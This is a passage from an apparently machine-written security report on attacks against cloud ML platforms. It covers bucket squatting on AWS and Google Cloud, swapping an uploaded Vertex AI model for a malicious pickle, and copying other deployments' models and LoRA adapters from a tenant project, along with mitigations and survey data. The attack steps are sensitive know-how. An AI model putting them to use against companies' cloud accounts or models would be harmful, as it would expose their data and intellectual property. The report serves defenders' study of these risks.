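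Aqua demonstrated an AWS account takeover through CloudFormation, not SageMaker. The files in the CloudFormation bucket were templates for creating resources. While the user was still filling in the remaining forms, the researchers' program added an administrator role to a template, and CloudFormation then created the role. This worked only if the user had permission to create roles. Changing a table of shoppers in SageMaker can produce a bad model but can't create an administrator, because the table contains no instructions for creating resources.

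### How hard the names were to guess

CloudFormation's bucket names included 12 random characters, each a lower-case letter or a digit, which gives 36<sup>12</sup> combinations, or about 4.7 × 10<sup>18</sup>. At a million guesses a second, an attacker would need about 150,000 years to try them all. SageMaker's bucket name had no random part, so anyone with the account number could guess it on the first try.

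The random characters gave less protection than this suggests, because AWS gave each customer the same 12 in every region. A company that published the name of its bucket in Virginia also revealed the name it would need in Frankfurt. In *Breaching AWS Accounts Through Shadow Resources*, Kadkoda, Katchinskiy and Itach report finding about 1,000 of these codes in open-source projects.

Anyone can send a request to a bucket's web address and see from the reply whether the bucket exists. Aqua Security proposed checking every region this way and registering all the names that were still free, a technique it called Bucket Monopoly. An attacker who does this doesn't have to predict which region a company will use next. AWS had 33 regions at the time, and some companies that Aqua looked at had AWS Glue buckets in only two to four of them. Even a company with a bucket in every region would be at risk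 when AWS opened a new one.

### How AWS fixed SageMaker

Aqua reported the SageMaker flaw on February 16, 2024, and AWS confirmed the fix on March 25. According to Aqua, all the services that AWS repaired take the same general approach when a bucket with the expected name already exists. The service adds a number to the name or asks the user to choose another.

The first CloudFormation fix stopped attackers from changing templates, but someone who had registered the bucket could still prevent the customer from uploading any. A service therefore needs another bucket name to use when the first is taken. Aqua reported the remaining problem on April 30, and AWS confirmed a second fix on June 26.

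Aqua demonstrated the SageMaker attack through Canvas and did not report whether SageMaker's Python library checks who owns a bucket before using it. A fix to Canvas would not necessarily change the library, so teams that use the library should choose a bucket themselves and confirm that their company owns it.

### Vertex AI Experiments

Google knew that predictable bucket names were dangerous well before it removed them from Vertex AI. In September 2025, *How to combat bucket squatting in five steps* (Amir and Mulugeta, 2025) advised Google Cloud customers to avoid such names. Google's own Python library for Vertex AI was still using one, made up of the customer's project ID, the words "vertex-staging" and the region.

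Amiad's *Kicking the Bucket* showed how an attacker could exploit this name through Vertex AI Experiments, a feature for comparing versions of a model. When a data scientist saved an experiment without naming a bucket, the library used the default one. An attacker who had already registered that bucket could hide code in the experiment's pickle files. The code ran when someone later loaded the experiment, in a cloud notebook or on their own computer, and could act as that person. Amiad published the research through Focal Security, which sells security assessments.

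On February 20, 2026, Google published the flaw as CVE-2026-2473 and rated it high severity. Google Cloud's *Security bulletins* list library versions from 1.21.0 up to, but not including, 1.133.0 as affected. According to Google Cloud's *Changelog*, version 1.133.0 came out on January 8 and required users to specify a location when they save a model to an experiment. This requirement removed the default bucket, whose name an attacker could predict.

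Google told customers that they did not need to do anything, although the flaw was in a library that runs on customers' machines. The public record, copied by GCVE (2026), labels the affected product an "exclusively hosted service", meaning one that only the provider runs. But on the day it said this, Google also told customers to update the same library because of a different flaw. Unless Google also changed something on its own servers, a data scientist with an old version could still save experiments to an attacker's bucket, so customers should update anyway.

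Amiad found the same mistake in two other Google products. In Gemini Enterprise, which answers questions using a company's own data, an attacker could have read and changed data on its way into the product. In Cloud Run, a service for running programs, the bucket name consisted of details in the program's public web address.

### Hijacking a model upload

Google's January fix covered experiments, but the library still used the same default bucket for ordinary model uploads. Hadad reported this to Google on March 5, 2026. Unit 42 had used a large language model to search the library's code for cloud resources whose names depended on a customer's project.

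Hadad tested versions 1.139.0 and 1.140.0, both less than two weeks old when he reported the flaw. The design is probably much older. In a proposed change to the library, Ark-kun (2021) added the step that copies a model from the user's machine to a bucket, and explained that the bucket's name included the region because the bucket belonged to one region.

The attack worked under these conditions:

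- **No existing bucket.** The company had not yet created the default bucket in that region, either because it had never used Vertex AI there or because it had always used other buckets.
- **No bucket named by the user.** The data scientist uploaded model files from outside Cloud Storage and let the library decide where to put them.
- **A known project ID.** The attacker knew the ID of the company's project, which is often public, and had a Google Cloud project of their own.

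None of this requires a mistake by the customer. A data scientist following ordinary instructions while using a region for the first time would meet the first two conditions.

Suppose the retailer's data scientist is about to upload her first model in Frankfurt. The attacker has already created the bucket and allowed anyone signed in to Google Cloud to read its files and add new ones. These settings give access to both the data scientist and the service agent that will later retrieve her model for Vertex AI. The attacker has also set up a program that runs whenever a file arrives.

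In Unit 42's test, the model arrived in the bucket at 0 milliseconds, and the attacker's program detected it at 804. By 1,433 milliseconds, the program had replaced the model with a malicious file. The attack succeeded because Google's service agent didn't read the file until 2,460 milliseconds, about a second later. Changing the file after that would have had no effect.

That was too little time to make the swap by hand, and a program that checked the bucket every few seconds would often have been too late. Unit 42 therefore used a program that started automatically when the file arrived.

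The model in the test was 601 bytes, and its replacement was 2,945. Real models can be millions of times larger. An attacker could replace a large model with a small file that only runs code, but the retailer might notice when the model failed to make predictions. To avoid this, the attacker would have to add code to the real model and save it again, which could take longer than the second or so available. Hadad did not report testing this.

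### Why deployment ran the attacker's code

The upload appeared to succeed, and the model registry showed a new model under the name the data scientist had given it. Replacing the file did not run any code, so the attacker had to wait for her to deploy the model.

When the user deployed the model, Google started a serving container, which loaded the pickled file and ran the attacker's code. In Unit 42's test, the code requested an access token from the metadata service and sent it to the researchers. The token belonged to an account in Google's tenant project and gave read access to other deployed models.

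According to Google's changelog, version 1.140.0 of the library added safeguards and warnings about code that runs when it loads a pickled model. Unit 42 found that this version was still vulnerable. The safeguards probably made no difference because Google's container, rather than the library on the data scientist's machine, loaded the model.

Saving the model in a format that can't run code would have blocked this last step. But the attacker would still have received a copy of the model, and could have replaced it with one that gave wrong answers.

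### The two fixes to Google's library

Google's first fix, released in version 1.144.0 on March 31, adds a random value to the end of the bucket name. An attacker who knows the project ID and the region can no longer work out which bucket to register.

A random name protects a customer only while attackers don't know it. CloudFormation's bucket names also had a random part, but AWS reused it and customers published the names. If the library had relied on the suffix alone, it would still have accepted a stranger's bucket whenever the stranger learned the name and created the bucket before the customer did.

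Version 1.148.0, released on April 15, therefore checks who owns the bucket before uploading a model. This check alone would have kept the retailer's model from the attacker. But with the old predictable names, an attacker could still have registered the bucket and made default uploads fail, much as Aqua found after the first CloudFormation fix. With both changes, an attacker can't easily find the bucket name, and if they do, the library rejects their bucket.

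Customers get these fixes only by updating the library. The Hacker News (2026) advised checking the version everywhere the library runs, including notebooks, training pipelines, and automated build and test jobs. A company could update its main prediction service and overlook a notebook that still uploads models with an old version.

The flaw in model uploads had no CVE number when The Hacker News reported it in June, and Google Cloud does not list it in its bulletins for Vertex AI. Many companies find outdated software with scanners that look up CVE numbers, so they may not get a warning about a notebook that has this flaw. A scanner would pass version 1.133.0 because it fixes the flaw in Vertex AI Experiments, although that version probably still had the upload flaw.

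### AWS's new bucket names

On March 12, 2026, AWS addressed the underlying problem of bucket names that anyone can register. AWS's *Amazon S3 introduces account regional namespaces for general purpose buckets* (2026) announced that customers could create buckets under names reserved for their own account.

Such a name starts with words the customer chooses and ends with the account number, the region and the letters "an". AWS's *Introducing account regional namespaces for Amazon S3 general purpose buckets* explains that S3 rejects anyone else's attempt to create a bucket with that ending. The retailer can use a predictable name because only the retailer can register it.

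| Type of name | Can another account register it? |
|---|---|
| New style, not yet in use | No |
| New style, after the customer deletes the bucket | No |
| Old style, not yet in use | Yes |
| Old style, while the customer has the bucket | No |
| Old style, after the customer deletes the bucket | Yes |

SageMaker's old default bucket name contained the account number and region but lacked the new ending, so the change does not protect it. Customers who use Canvas in a new region still depend on AWS's 2024 fix to SageMaker, unless AWS has since moved SageMaker to the new names. AWS did not mention such a move in the announcement.

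The new names are also optional. According to AWS's *Namespaces for general purpose buckets*, S3 still creates buckets in the shared namespace by default. In One Cloud Please's *Bucketsquatting is (Finally) Dead* (2026), Mckay welcomed the change after about a decade of reporting such problems, but conceded that bucketsquatting was "dying, not dead". Templates already published will keep producing old-style names until someone edits them.

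A company can require the new names with a policy that blocks the creation of any other bucket. AWS's *Migrate to Amazon S3 account regional namespaces* recommends starting with test accounts, because enforcing the policy too early disrupts teams that have not switched. The policy could also block software that automatically creates old-style buckets. Long names may also need shortening. In Virginia, the required ending takes up 26 of the 63 characters that S3 allows, which leaves 37 for the customer.

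Customers can't rename existing buckets, so to switch, the retailer would have to create a new bucket, copy its files there and update every program, policy and training job that uses the old name. AWS says most customers don't need to do this. Squatters can't take the old name while the retailer keeps the bucket, so switching would bring little benefit unless the retailer wants to delete it.

### Deleted buckets

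After a company deletes an old-style bucket, anyone can claim its name, and a program the company has forgotten may still send files there. Amir and Mulugeta cite an experiment by the security company watchTowr Labs, which took control of about 150 abandoned buckets. Over two months, the buckets received more than 8 million requests, including some from banks, government agencies and military networks.

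AWS and Google suggest emptying an unwanted bucket and keeping it. An empty bucket costs almost nothing, and nobody else can take its name while it exists. The drawback is that buckets that seem to serve no purpose accumulate, and an administrator may eventually delete them. A note explaining why each bucket is there would help.

### Checking who owns a bucket on AWS

Aqua Security recommends that customers check whether someone else has already registered the bucket names their software would use. An administrator lists these names for each region and sends S3 a request for each one, specifying the account that should own the bucket. S3 denies access if a different account owns it. The administrator may also get this error if they lack permission to view the company's own bucket, so it calls for investigation but doesn't prove an attack.

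This check finds only buckets that exist when the administrator runs it. To block later attacks, a company can add a condition to the roles its jobs and notebooks use, limiting them to buckets in its own account. AWS then refuses the request even if the software picks an attacker's bucket.

AmazonSageMakerFullAccess instead allows access to buckets with "sagemaker" in their names, which can include an attacker's. As with role passing, the administrator has to replace the broad policy or explicitly deny access to other accounts' buckets.

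Some jobs need data from another account, such as a supplier's, and the administrator must allow for those. People may also remove the protection to get past an error. When AWS created a role for EMR Studio, a working environment for large-scale data processing, it included the ownership condition, so the set-up failed if an attacker had registered the bucket. But the attack worked if the user got past the error by choosing an existing role without the condition, or by creating a role from the permissions that AWS displayed on the page, which left the condition out.

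### Protecting uploads to Vertex AI

On Vertex AI, naming a staging bucket that the company already owns prevents the upload hijack, even with an old version of the library. Hadad recommends both this and updating the library. Data scientists have to remember to name the bucket in every script, so a team would do better to put the setting in shared code.

Google also lets a company put its web domain in a bucket's name, and only someone who has proved to Google that they control the domain can create such a bucket. If the retailer kept its models in a bucket whose name ends in its domain, an attacker could not register similar names for other regions. Buckets with ordinary names remain open to squatting. According to One Cloud Please, Azure's storage accounts have a similar problem, and their 24-character name limit makes it worse by leaving companies little room for a random suffix.

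In *Mitigating Bucket Squatting in Google Cloud*, Amiad recommends VPC Service Controls, the network boundary that can also stop a malicious agent from sending data to the internet. A company can set the boundary so that programs inside it can use only buckets that are also inside. This protects the company from similar mistakes, known or undiscovered, in other Google services.

If a data scientist uploads a model from a laptop outside the boundary, her files could still reach an attacker's bucket, although the boundary might then prevent Google's service agent from bringing the altered model back. The boundary can also interrupt legitimate work with buckets in other projects. Amiad suggests trying it first in a mode that records what it would have blocked, then adding exceptions for the buckets the company uses.

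## Copying other models from Vertex AI's serving infrastructure

The researchers who hijacked a model upload in 2026 obtained a token that could read the customer's other deployed models. The token's account had the same name as the one Unit 42 used to copy models in 2024, when it exploited the second of the two flaws it described in *ModeLeak*. Both times, the attacker's code ran inside one deployed model and read other models' files.

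Suppose the retailer serves three models from one Google Cloud project. One predicts which shoppers will leave, another flags fraudulent orders, and the third is a language model tuned on old support chats to answer customers' questions. A data scientist then adds a free model from a public website to sort product photos. If the new model contains hidden code, an attacker could use it to copy the other three.

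### Why one model could reach the others

Vertex AI serves models from tenant projects, which separate the retailer's models from another company's but not the photo model from the fraud model.

According to Google Cloud's *Custom container requirements for inference*, when a customer registers a model, Vertex AI copies the model's files into a second bucket, which Google manages. The serving container loads the files from this copy, and its default account has permission to read them.

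In the tenant project that Unit 42 examined, the account could read the files of every deployed model, although that permission could have been limited to the files of the model in the container. Even if the retailer let only two people open the bucket where it keeps the fraud model, that would not protect the copy in the tenant project.

### From an altered container to other teams' models

The Hacker News named the Unit 42 researchers as Ofir Balassiano and Ofir Shaty. They exported a harmless model from the registry, along with a settings file that specified the container image for running it. They replaced that image with their own, which opened a reverse shell, then imported the model again and deployed it to an endpoint.

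When the container started, the researchers had a command line in the tenant project. It ran as the serving account, which Google calls custom-online-prediction. They couldn't list the account's permissions, but they could check with Google Cloud whether it held a particular one, and they learned this way that their access was read-only.

They next listed the project's Kubernetes clusters, which are groups of machines that Kubernetes uses to run containers. The malicious model was running on one of the three. The serving account could fetch the credentials for connecting to a cluster. Google had also linked it to accounts inside Kubernetes, so the researchers could look around there too. They tried to create, change and delete resources and to run commands in other containers, but they didn't have permission to do any of this.

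The researchers could still list the running containers and see where each image came from. Google stores the image for each new deployment in a separate repository in the tenant project, and the serving account could read these repositories. The researchers didn't have permission to start a new container from an image, so they used the account's token to download the images to a computer outside the platform.

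Unit 42's researchers first downloaded two versions of their own malicious image. Elsewhere in the clusters, they found images from other teams' deployments in the same project, and could download those too. The published addresses of these images all end in the same name and version label, which suggests that the images contained Google's standard serving program. That program would be of little use to a thief without the model files. But a customer that builds its own container can put the model inside the image, and a thief who copied that image would have the whole model.

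The model files were in the tenant project's buckets. The researchers listed the buckets and copied the files of every model deployed to an endpoint. Each file's path contained a deployment ID, which they matched to a model in the customer's registry. An attacker without access to that registry could copy the same files but might have to work out what each model was for.

### Why read-only access was enough

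The serving account's limits prevented the researchers from altering the other models, so they couldn't have changed the fraud model to approve stolen cards. But copying a model requires only permission to read its files, and the model would have kept working normally for its owner.

The retailer would probably have had trouble noticing the theft, because the copying took place in a project that Google owns, where customers can't normally inspect the logs. The only sign visible outside that project might have been an unexpected connection from the photo model to the internet.

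Besides listing resources, read-only access let the researchers obtain cluster credentials and download images, and the token worked outside the container. An administrator who saw that an account could only view resources might reasonably have considered it low-risk.

Attackers gained more if they had no existing access to the project. A data scientist with ordinary rights in the project could often have exported the churn and fraud models from the registry anyway. The creator of a free photo model had no such rights, but could have copied those models once someone at the retailer deployed the photo model.

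### Adapters for tuned language models

When Unit 42 opened a tuned language model in Google's console, the export button was greyed out, so even the data scientist could not have exported the support model. But the researchers found files for such models in the tenant project's buckets and copied them.

These files were adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that fine-tuning adds to a large base model. The usual method is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. Ran, He and colleagues (2025), in *LoRA-Leak*, describe how it changes a layer of a model. The layer's original weights form a table *W* with *d* rows and *k* columns, and training leaves them as they are. It adds the product of two much smaller tables:

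*W*′ = *W* + *AB*

Table *A* has *d* rows and *r* columns, and *B* has *r* rows and *k* columns. The number *r*, called the rank, is small. A layer with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has about 16.8 million weights. At rank 16, *A* and *B* together have 131,072, less than 1% as many. A company can therefore tune a very large model and get a file that is easy to store and steal.

Google Cloud's *Adaptation of Large Foundation Models* (2023) explains why the adapters were in the tenant project. After tuning, Vertex AI uploads the adapter to a bucket in the customer's tenant project for serving. When a shopper asks the support model a question, the platform loads the adapter from the bucket and sends it with the question to a separate service that holds the base model. That service does not keep the adapter after answering. Many customers can share a base model this way, each with their own adapter.

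In the same paper, Google promised that customers would have "sole access to use any adapter models". The serving account's permissions went against the spirit of that promise, because they exposed the adapters to any code running in another of the customer's deployments. Google also planned to let customers encrypt stored adapters with their own keys. Such encryption protects against someone who obtains the stored data without permission to read it, so it probably wouldn't have stopped an account that Google allowed to open the files.

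### What Unit 42 took

Unit 42 copied its own company's models. The customer project was a test project, and the other teams with deployments in it appear to have been colleagues. The researchers did not report reaching another customer's tenant project or copying another customer's models.

The researchers did not obtain the base model's weights either. In the design Google described in July 2023, those weights were in the separate service, so copying every bucket in the tenant project would not have exposed them. One of Unit 42's screenshots shows work from December 2023, so the design was probably still much the same when the researchers ran their tests. Google Cloud still refers customers to the 2023 paper for details on how it serves adapters.

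Unit 42 called the adapters "an invaluable target for attackers" but did not report running one outside Google's platform or recovering training data from one. Its experiment therefore showed that the files were exposed, but not how useful they would be to an attacker.

### The serving account in 2026

In 2026, Hadad reached a serving account through the hijacked upload. It was also named custom-online-prediction, and its token had the broad cloud-platform scope.

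The token let Hadad find and read files from other deployments in the same tenant project. They included a complete model with its trained weights, saved in the format of the machine learning library TensorFlow. These deployments were again in the researchers' own test environment. The attack was "cross-tenant" because an outsider with a separate Google Cloud project could get code into the victim's deployment. That code could then read the victim's other models, but not those of unrelated customers.

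| | Unit 42, 2024 | Hadad, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| How the code got in | Imported model with an altered container image | Model file replaced during upload |
| Other deployments' model files | Copied, including adapters | Read, including a complete TensorFlow model; no mention of adapters |
| Other deployments' images | Downloaded | Addresses of Google's internal images seen in logs |
| Kubernetes clusters | Opened with read-only rights | Names seen in logs |
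| Customer's BigQuery | No access reported | Names of datasets and tables, and lists of who can open the datasets |

The access to BigQuery is more surprising than the access to model files. A model server has to read a model, but it has no obvious need to list the tables in the customer's data warehouse. These tables are also in the customer's own project, so the token gave access from Google's side to the retailer's project.

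Hadad reported seeing only the names of the tables, not their contents. Names alone can reveal, for example, that the retailer keeps a table of customer complaints or is preparing to close some of its shops. The access lists would also show an intruder which service accounts can open each dataset, and therefore which to target next.

The tenant project's logs showed which other deployments were active and the names of the clusters they ran on. In 2024, Unit 42 had to explore the clusters to find such details, but an intruder who could read the logs might learn much of this without connecting to a cluster.

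### Whether the 2024 fix failed

Unit 42 wrote in 2024 that Google had "implemented fixes to eliminate these specific issues", but did not describe the fixes. Google did not announce them in its security bulletins for Vertex AI, which contain nothing dated between October 2023 and February 2026.

About 16 months after Unit 42 published *ModeLeak*, code in one deployment could again read another deployment's files. The fix may have failed, or Google may have blocked the downloading of images and the use of cluster credentials but left the buckets readable. Google may also have closed off everything Unit 42 found and then restored some access while changing how the platform serves models. The account's name does not show which of these happened, because Google can change an account's permissions without renaming it.

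Hadad did not compare the two sets of permissions or report trying to repeat the earlier steps. He also did not mention adapters, so it is unclear whether they were still exposed in 2026. A customer can reasonably conclude that the 2024 fix did not permanently separate the models in a tenant project, but cannot conclude that Google left the original flaw in place.

The two fixes that Hadad described in 2026 leave a similar gap. They stop an outsider from hijacking an upload by changing how Google's Python library chooses and checks a bucket, but they don't change what the serving account can read. The attack with the malicious photo model doesn't depend on a flaw in the library, because the retailer's own data scientist deploys the model. Google may have narrowed the serving account's permissions without announcing it, but customers would be unwise to count on that.

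Google Cloud's documentation guarantees only that the default serving account can read the model's files. Developers can use it to work out what will run, but not what an intruder could access.

### What a thief could do with a stolen model

A complete model is the most useful thing to steal because the thief can run it anywhere. A competitor could use the retailer's churn model without paying to collect the data or train it. The fraud model might be worth more to a criminal, who could test thousands of made-up orders on a private copy and learn which ones it accepts. The retailer would not see these tests, only the orders that the criminal then submitted expecting them to pass.

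To make a working copy of a tuned model from its adapter, a thief also needs the right base model. Some base models are public. Google Cloud's *Tune an open model* explains how to tune Meta's Llama on Vertex AI, and customers can export the result and deploy it elsewhere. A thief with the adapter for such a model could download the same base model and combine the two.

According to a reply in *Download a fine tuned model*, a thread on Google's developer forum, Gemini models exist only within Google's infrastructure. An attacker who stole a Gemini adapter would therefore need to make Google's service accept it, which Unit 42 did not demonstrate. Unit 42's warning that attackers could replicate a company's tuning is most convincing for adapters whose base model is public.

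A stolen adapter may also reveal whether a particular support chat was in its training data, though it doesn't contain the chats as readable text. Ran and colleagues tested this with adapters for three language models, assuming the attacker had both the adapter and its base model.

Their best attacks compare how well the tuned model and the base model predict a piece of text. The tuned model may predict a message well simply because the message is ordinary, but if it does much better than the base model, the message is more likely to have been in the training data. Comparing against the base model consistently made the attacks stronger.

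With Llama 2 as the base model, the attacks scored 0.775 on medical exam questions, 0.765 on news articles and 0.721 on conversations with an assistant. A score of 0.5 would be no better than guessing, while 0.775 means the attack would rank a text from the training data above one from outside it about 78% of the time. The result for any one text is far from certain, and the thief must already have the text to test it. But the attack could matter if the adapter came from a clinic and the text was a patient's record.

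Ran and colleagues found two ways to reduce this risk without making the model much less useful. One is dropout, which randomly ignores parts of the model during training, and the other is to leave certain layers untuned. Both help a company that controls its own training settings, but only if it applies them before anyone steals the adapter.

A thief who has only the adapter would probably learn less. Rane (2026), in *Embedding-Space Fingerprinting of LoRA Fine-Tunes*, trained 36 adapters for a small language model on 18 datasets from five subject areas, such as medicine and computer code. A classifier that used only statistics about an adapter's weights identified the subject area correctly 42% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Rane cautioned against treating this result as established, because a stricter calculation that allowed for the similarity between adapters trained on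 the same dataset gave a range of 19% to 64%, which includes the 20% expected from guessing.

The classifier did better, at 64%, when it used only the text that each tuned model generated. Anyone allowed to ask the retailer's support model questions could collect such text without stealing anything. A thief may therefore get a better broad idea of what a company trained its model on from the model's answers than from a stolen adapter.

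### What would have stopped the copying

Unit 42 recommended keeping test and production environments separate. This should work well on Vertex AI because Google creates separate tenant projects for each customer project. If the retailer had first deployed the photo model in a test project, the model's code could have copied only the other models in that project. The retailer would need to keep valuable models out of the test project, which is inconvenient when a team wants to test a new model alongside production models.

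The protection ends when the photo model moves to production. Malicious code could stay inactive during testing and start copying files only after the move. A company with one especially valuable model could give it its own project, so that no other deployment shares its tenant project. This adds endpoints and permissions to manage, but it doesn't depend on anyone recognising a malicious model.

Vetting imported models could have stopped the 2024 attack if the reviewers had checked the container image, where Unit 42 hid its code. A scanner that searched only the model files for dangerous pickle instructions would have missed it. The retailer could allow only images that its own staff had built or approved, and scan the model files as well.

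Vetting models before upload would not have stopped the 2026 attack, because the attacker replaced the model after the data scientist had sent it. To catch the replacement, the retailer would have to compare the registered file with the original before deploying it.

Restricting who may deploy models also gives only partial protection. It would stop a junior employee who tries to deploy a model found online, or an intruder who has taken over an account with few rights, but not an authorised data scientist who trusts the wrong model or unknowingly deploys one that somebody has swapped. Most staff and programs that use a model don't need to deploy anything, though, and Google Cloud's access control guide describes a custom role that lets them request predictions from an endpoint without controlling it.

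The retailer could also replace the photo model's default service account with one of its own. Google automatically lets such an account read the bucket that holds the model's files, and the retailer would grant it no other permissions. This should prevent the container's code from using the default account's wider access, although neither Unit 42 nor Hadad reported testing it.

The retailer would need to replace the default account on every deployment whose code it doesn't fully trust. After the upload hijack, that could include models its own staff had trained. Attaching the new account to the fraud model would not protect that model's files, because the thief's code runs under the photo model's account.

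## How common the risky settings are, and whether attackers have used them

Replacing default accounts takes work, and surveys suggest that many companies leave risky defaults in place. The main figures come from Tenable and Orca Security, which scan their customers' cloud accounts for weaknesses and sell tools for fixing them.

### Settings on SageMaker notebooks

The newest figures for SageMaker are in Orca Security's *2026 State of AI Security Report* (2026), which covers production accounts at more than 1,200 organisations in the second quarter of 2026. About 19.5% of those organisations, or about 230, used SageMaker. The earlier edition, the *2024 State of AI Security Report* (2024), used data from January to August 2024.

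| Setting on SageMaker notebooks | Organisations, 2024 | Organisations, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Root access | 98% | 75.8% |
| Newer metadata service not required | 77% | 47.9% |
| Role with administrator rights | 4% | 6.3% |

A notebook's user can act as its role without root, so the fall in root access matters less than it seems. The newer metadata service requires a program to open a session before requesting credentials, which stops some attacks that trick a program into fetching credentials for an outsider. It doesn't stop code already running on the notebook from getting them.

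Administrator rights are the most dangerous of the three, because an intruder who can run code on a notebook with those rights can control the whole AWS account. But 6.3% is only about 15 organisations, so the rise since 2024 may come from a few companies.

Orca Security also says that 80% of organisations using SageMaker run with all five of the platform's insecure defaults. That can't be right, because one of the five, the metadata setting, affects only 47.9% of them.

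Tenable's *Cloud AI Risk Report 2025* (2025) found root access at 91% of organisations that had set up SageMaker. AWSInsider's *Cloud AI Risk Report Highlights Amazon SageMaker Root Access Exposures* (2025) says Tenable collected the data between December 2022 and November 2024, so some of it is now four years old.

Tenable counts an organisation if even one of its notebooks allows root access, so large customers are more likely to be counted. If each notebook had a one-in-ten chance of allowing it, a company with 20 notebooks would have an 88% chance of being counted.

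### Strong roles that nobody uses

An attacker who can pass roles to SageMaker needs only to find a powerful role, even one that nobody uses. Tenable's *Cloud and AI Security Risk Report 2026* (2026) found that 18% of organisations had roles that AWS's AI services could assume and that had high or critical excess permissions. The report's AI data runs to December 2025.

A Tenable press release (2026) called these "administrative permissions", which probably overstates the finding. *The Cloud and AI Velocity Trap* (Tenable, 2026) found roles in the critical group at only 13% of organisations. The figures also include roles for other AI services, such as Amazon Bedrock, which gives customers access to hosted language models.

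Tenable found that 73% of SageMaker roles were inactive. Deleting unused roles reduces the risk and is likely to disrupt few people.

### Default bucket names

Orca Security puts the share of SageMaker organisations with at least one predictable bucket name at 86% in its summary and 92.9% in its detailed chapter. The 92.9% may be a copying error, because Orca gives the same figure for Vertex AI customers without their own encryption keys.

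When the report says that use of these names has nearly doubled since 2024, it is comparing a share of buckets then (45%) with a share of organisations now. A company with one old-style bucket and nine others would count as 10% by the first method and 100% by the second.

Neither figure measures how many companies are vulnerable to bucket squatting, which is a risk only in regions where a company has no bucket yet. An outsider who guesses an existing bucket's name still needs permission to open its files. Orca Security found predictable names among buckets created after AWS's fix, so some software or customers evidently still use them.

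Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* (2026) gives some idea of how many companies have protection. In September 2026, 55% of the AWS customers it studied had at least one policy restricting access by account, organisation or network, up from 40% in 2025. Most had put the restriction on their own buckets, which doesn't stop their software from sending files to a stranger's bucket. Restrictions on a private network's connection to AWS, or on accounts across the organisation, could block such an upload, but only 19% had the first and 2.3% had the second. Datadog did not count conditions on individual roles, which Aqua recommends.

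### Vertex AI and Azure Machine Learning

Tenable's *Who's Afraid of AI Risk in Cloud Environments?* (2025) reported that 77% of organisations using Vertex AI Workbench, a notebook service, had at least one notebook running under the default service account for Compute Engine, Google's virtual machine service. About a fifth of the Google Cloud customers in the survey used Workbench, so roughly 15% of all the Google Cloud customers surveyed had such a notebook.

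Tenable calls this account overprivileged. The roles the account holds in each project determine what a notebook could reach through it. It isn't one of the service agents that Unit 42 and XM Cyber took over. The percentage doesn't show how many companies run training jobs under the Custom Code Service Agent, or how many give people the Viewer role on projects with Ray clusters.

Orca Security also counted 376 vulnerability alerts for Google's Vertex AI Python library, which had the bucket-squatting flaws. Orca did not say which flaws caused the alerts, and scanners that rely on CVE numbers would have missed the flaw in model uploads.

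Orca's Azure figures cover Azure OpenAI, and Tenable's cover Cognitive Services. Both services are separate from Azure Machine Learning, so the figures don't show how many workspaces leave single sign-on enabled or let too many people write to the storage account.

### What a vendor's customers can show

The organisations in these surveys all used the vendor's products. Companies that pay for security tools may be more careful than average, in which case the risky settings would be more common elsewhere. But these companies may also be larger, with more notebooks and so a greater chance that at least one has a risky setting. It's hard to tell which effect is stronger.

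Some customers probably changed their settings because the vendor warned them. This and changes in the mix of Orca's customers could each explain part of the fall in root access in Orca's figures. The surveys are good evidence that risky defaults are widespread, but they don't provide a reliable percentage for all users of a platform.

### How easily attackers can find account numbers

Aqua Security's count of AWS account numbers on GitHub may include the same number many times. Its research also includes a better count by Jarom Brown, who collected nearly 197,000 different account numbers by working backwards from bucket names. Another list has more than 38,000 numbers known to be valid, and a third includes the account numbers of many large organisations.

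These lists would be useful to an attacker who doesn't care whose data they get, but an attacker who wants the retailer's data needs the retailer's own number, which might not be on a list.

There seems to be no similar count of Google project IDs, so it isn't clear how many an attacker could collect from published code.

### Real attacks on AWS accounts

Attackers have broken into cloud accounts to use AI services. TechNadu's *AI-Assisted Cloud Intrusion Compromises AWS Environment in 8 Minutes* describes an intruder who gained full control of an AWS account on November 28, 2025. Sysdig, the security company that investigated, found that the intruder started with credentials left in public S3 buckets.

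The intruder then gained more rights by changing the code of a Lambda function. This case shows that real attackers use the technique behind Grzelak's attack on SageMaker notebooks, though on a different service.

After taking over the account, the intruder ran language models through Bedrock and started a powerful virtual machine for machine learning. Running models on somebody else's account is called LLMjacking. *Hackers Hijack AWS Account to Run Paid AI Models in LLMjacking Attack* (Ahmed, 2026) reports another case, in which attackers used a leaked administrator key to subscribe to models. Orca Security cites charges of up to $46,000 a day for one victim.

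LLMjacking is expensive for the victim, but it's different from copying a company's own model or reading its training data. Someone with an administrator key also doesn't need a flaw in SageMaker to gain more rights. Old keys are also common. Datadog found that 30% of AWS users with access keys had a key more than three years old, up from 20% in 2023.

In October 2026, attackers used credentials from an AWS account associated with Qubole, a data platform company, to enter its customers' accounts. Morrow, Johnstone and Read (2026), in *Trusted by Default*, explain that the customers had created roles that trusted Qubole's account. The attackers used these roles to collect secrets and open files in S3. The role that Databricks' setup left in Palo Alto Networks' test account posed a similar risk, but only the researchers exploited it.

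### Whether anyone has exploited the disclosed flaws

None of those three cases shows an attacker using a disclosed flaw in SageMaker, Vertex AI or Azure Machine Learning. The closest case to confirmed abuse of one of the platforms is probably AMBERSQUID, a cryptocurrency mining operation that Sysdig reportedly found using SageMaker notebooks in 2023. Mining uses the victim's computing power and requires permission to create a notebook but not a stronger role.

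Attackers have also targeted software that the platforms use. Orca Security cites a 2024 campaign that compromised hundreds of Ray clusters and another that installed miners through Jupyter notebooks. In both, the attackers looked for systems exposed to the public internet. This route differs from the one in Google's console, where a Viewer could open a shell.

In 2025, attackers also uploaded malicious pickle-based models to Hugging Face, compressed in an unusual format to get past its scanner. A company that deployed one on SageMaker or Vertex AI could face the attacks that Aqua and Unit 42 demonstrated, but Orca does not report any such case.

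Surveys sometimes don't distinguish attacks from demonstrations. In a chapter on infrastructure "under active targeting", Orca Security cites Unit 42's research on Vertex AI agents as part of a shift in how attackers work. But Unit 42 ran that test in its own environment, so it shows that such an attack is possible but not that anyone has carried one out.

A 2026 flaw in SageMaker's Python library could expose a key, which someone could use to alter training files and run code. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-1777*, an entry in a vulnerability tracker, lists no known attacks using the flaw. This is weak evidence that nobody has exploited it, since the tracker could list only attacks that somebody had noticed and reported.

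AWS was in a better position to look for past bucket squatting. It told Aqua that its teams were investigating and that it would "contact customers directly" if the reported issues had affected them. Aqua's article does not give the result. Customers who never heard from AWS can't be sure they were unaffected, because they can't tell how far back the investigation went or what it could detect.

### Which actions leave a trace

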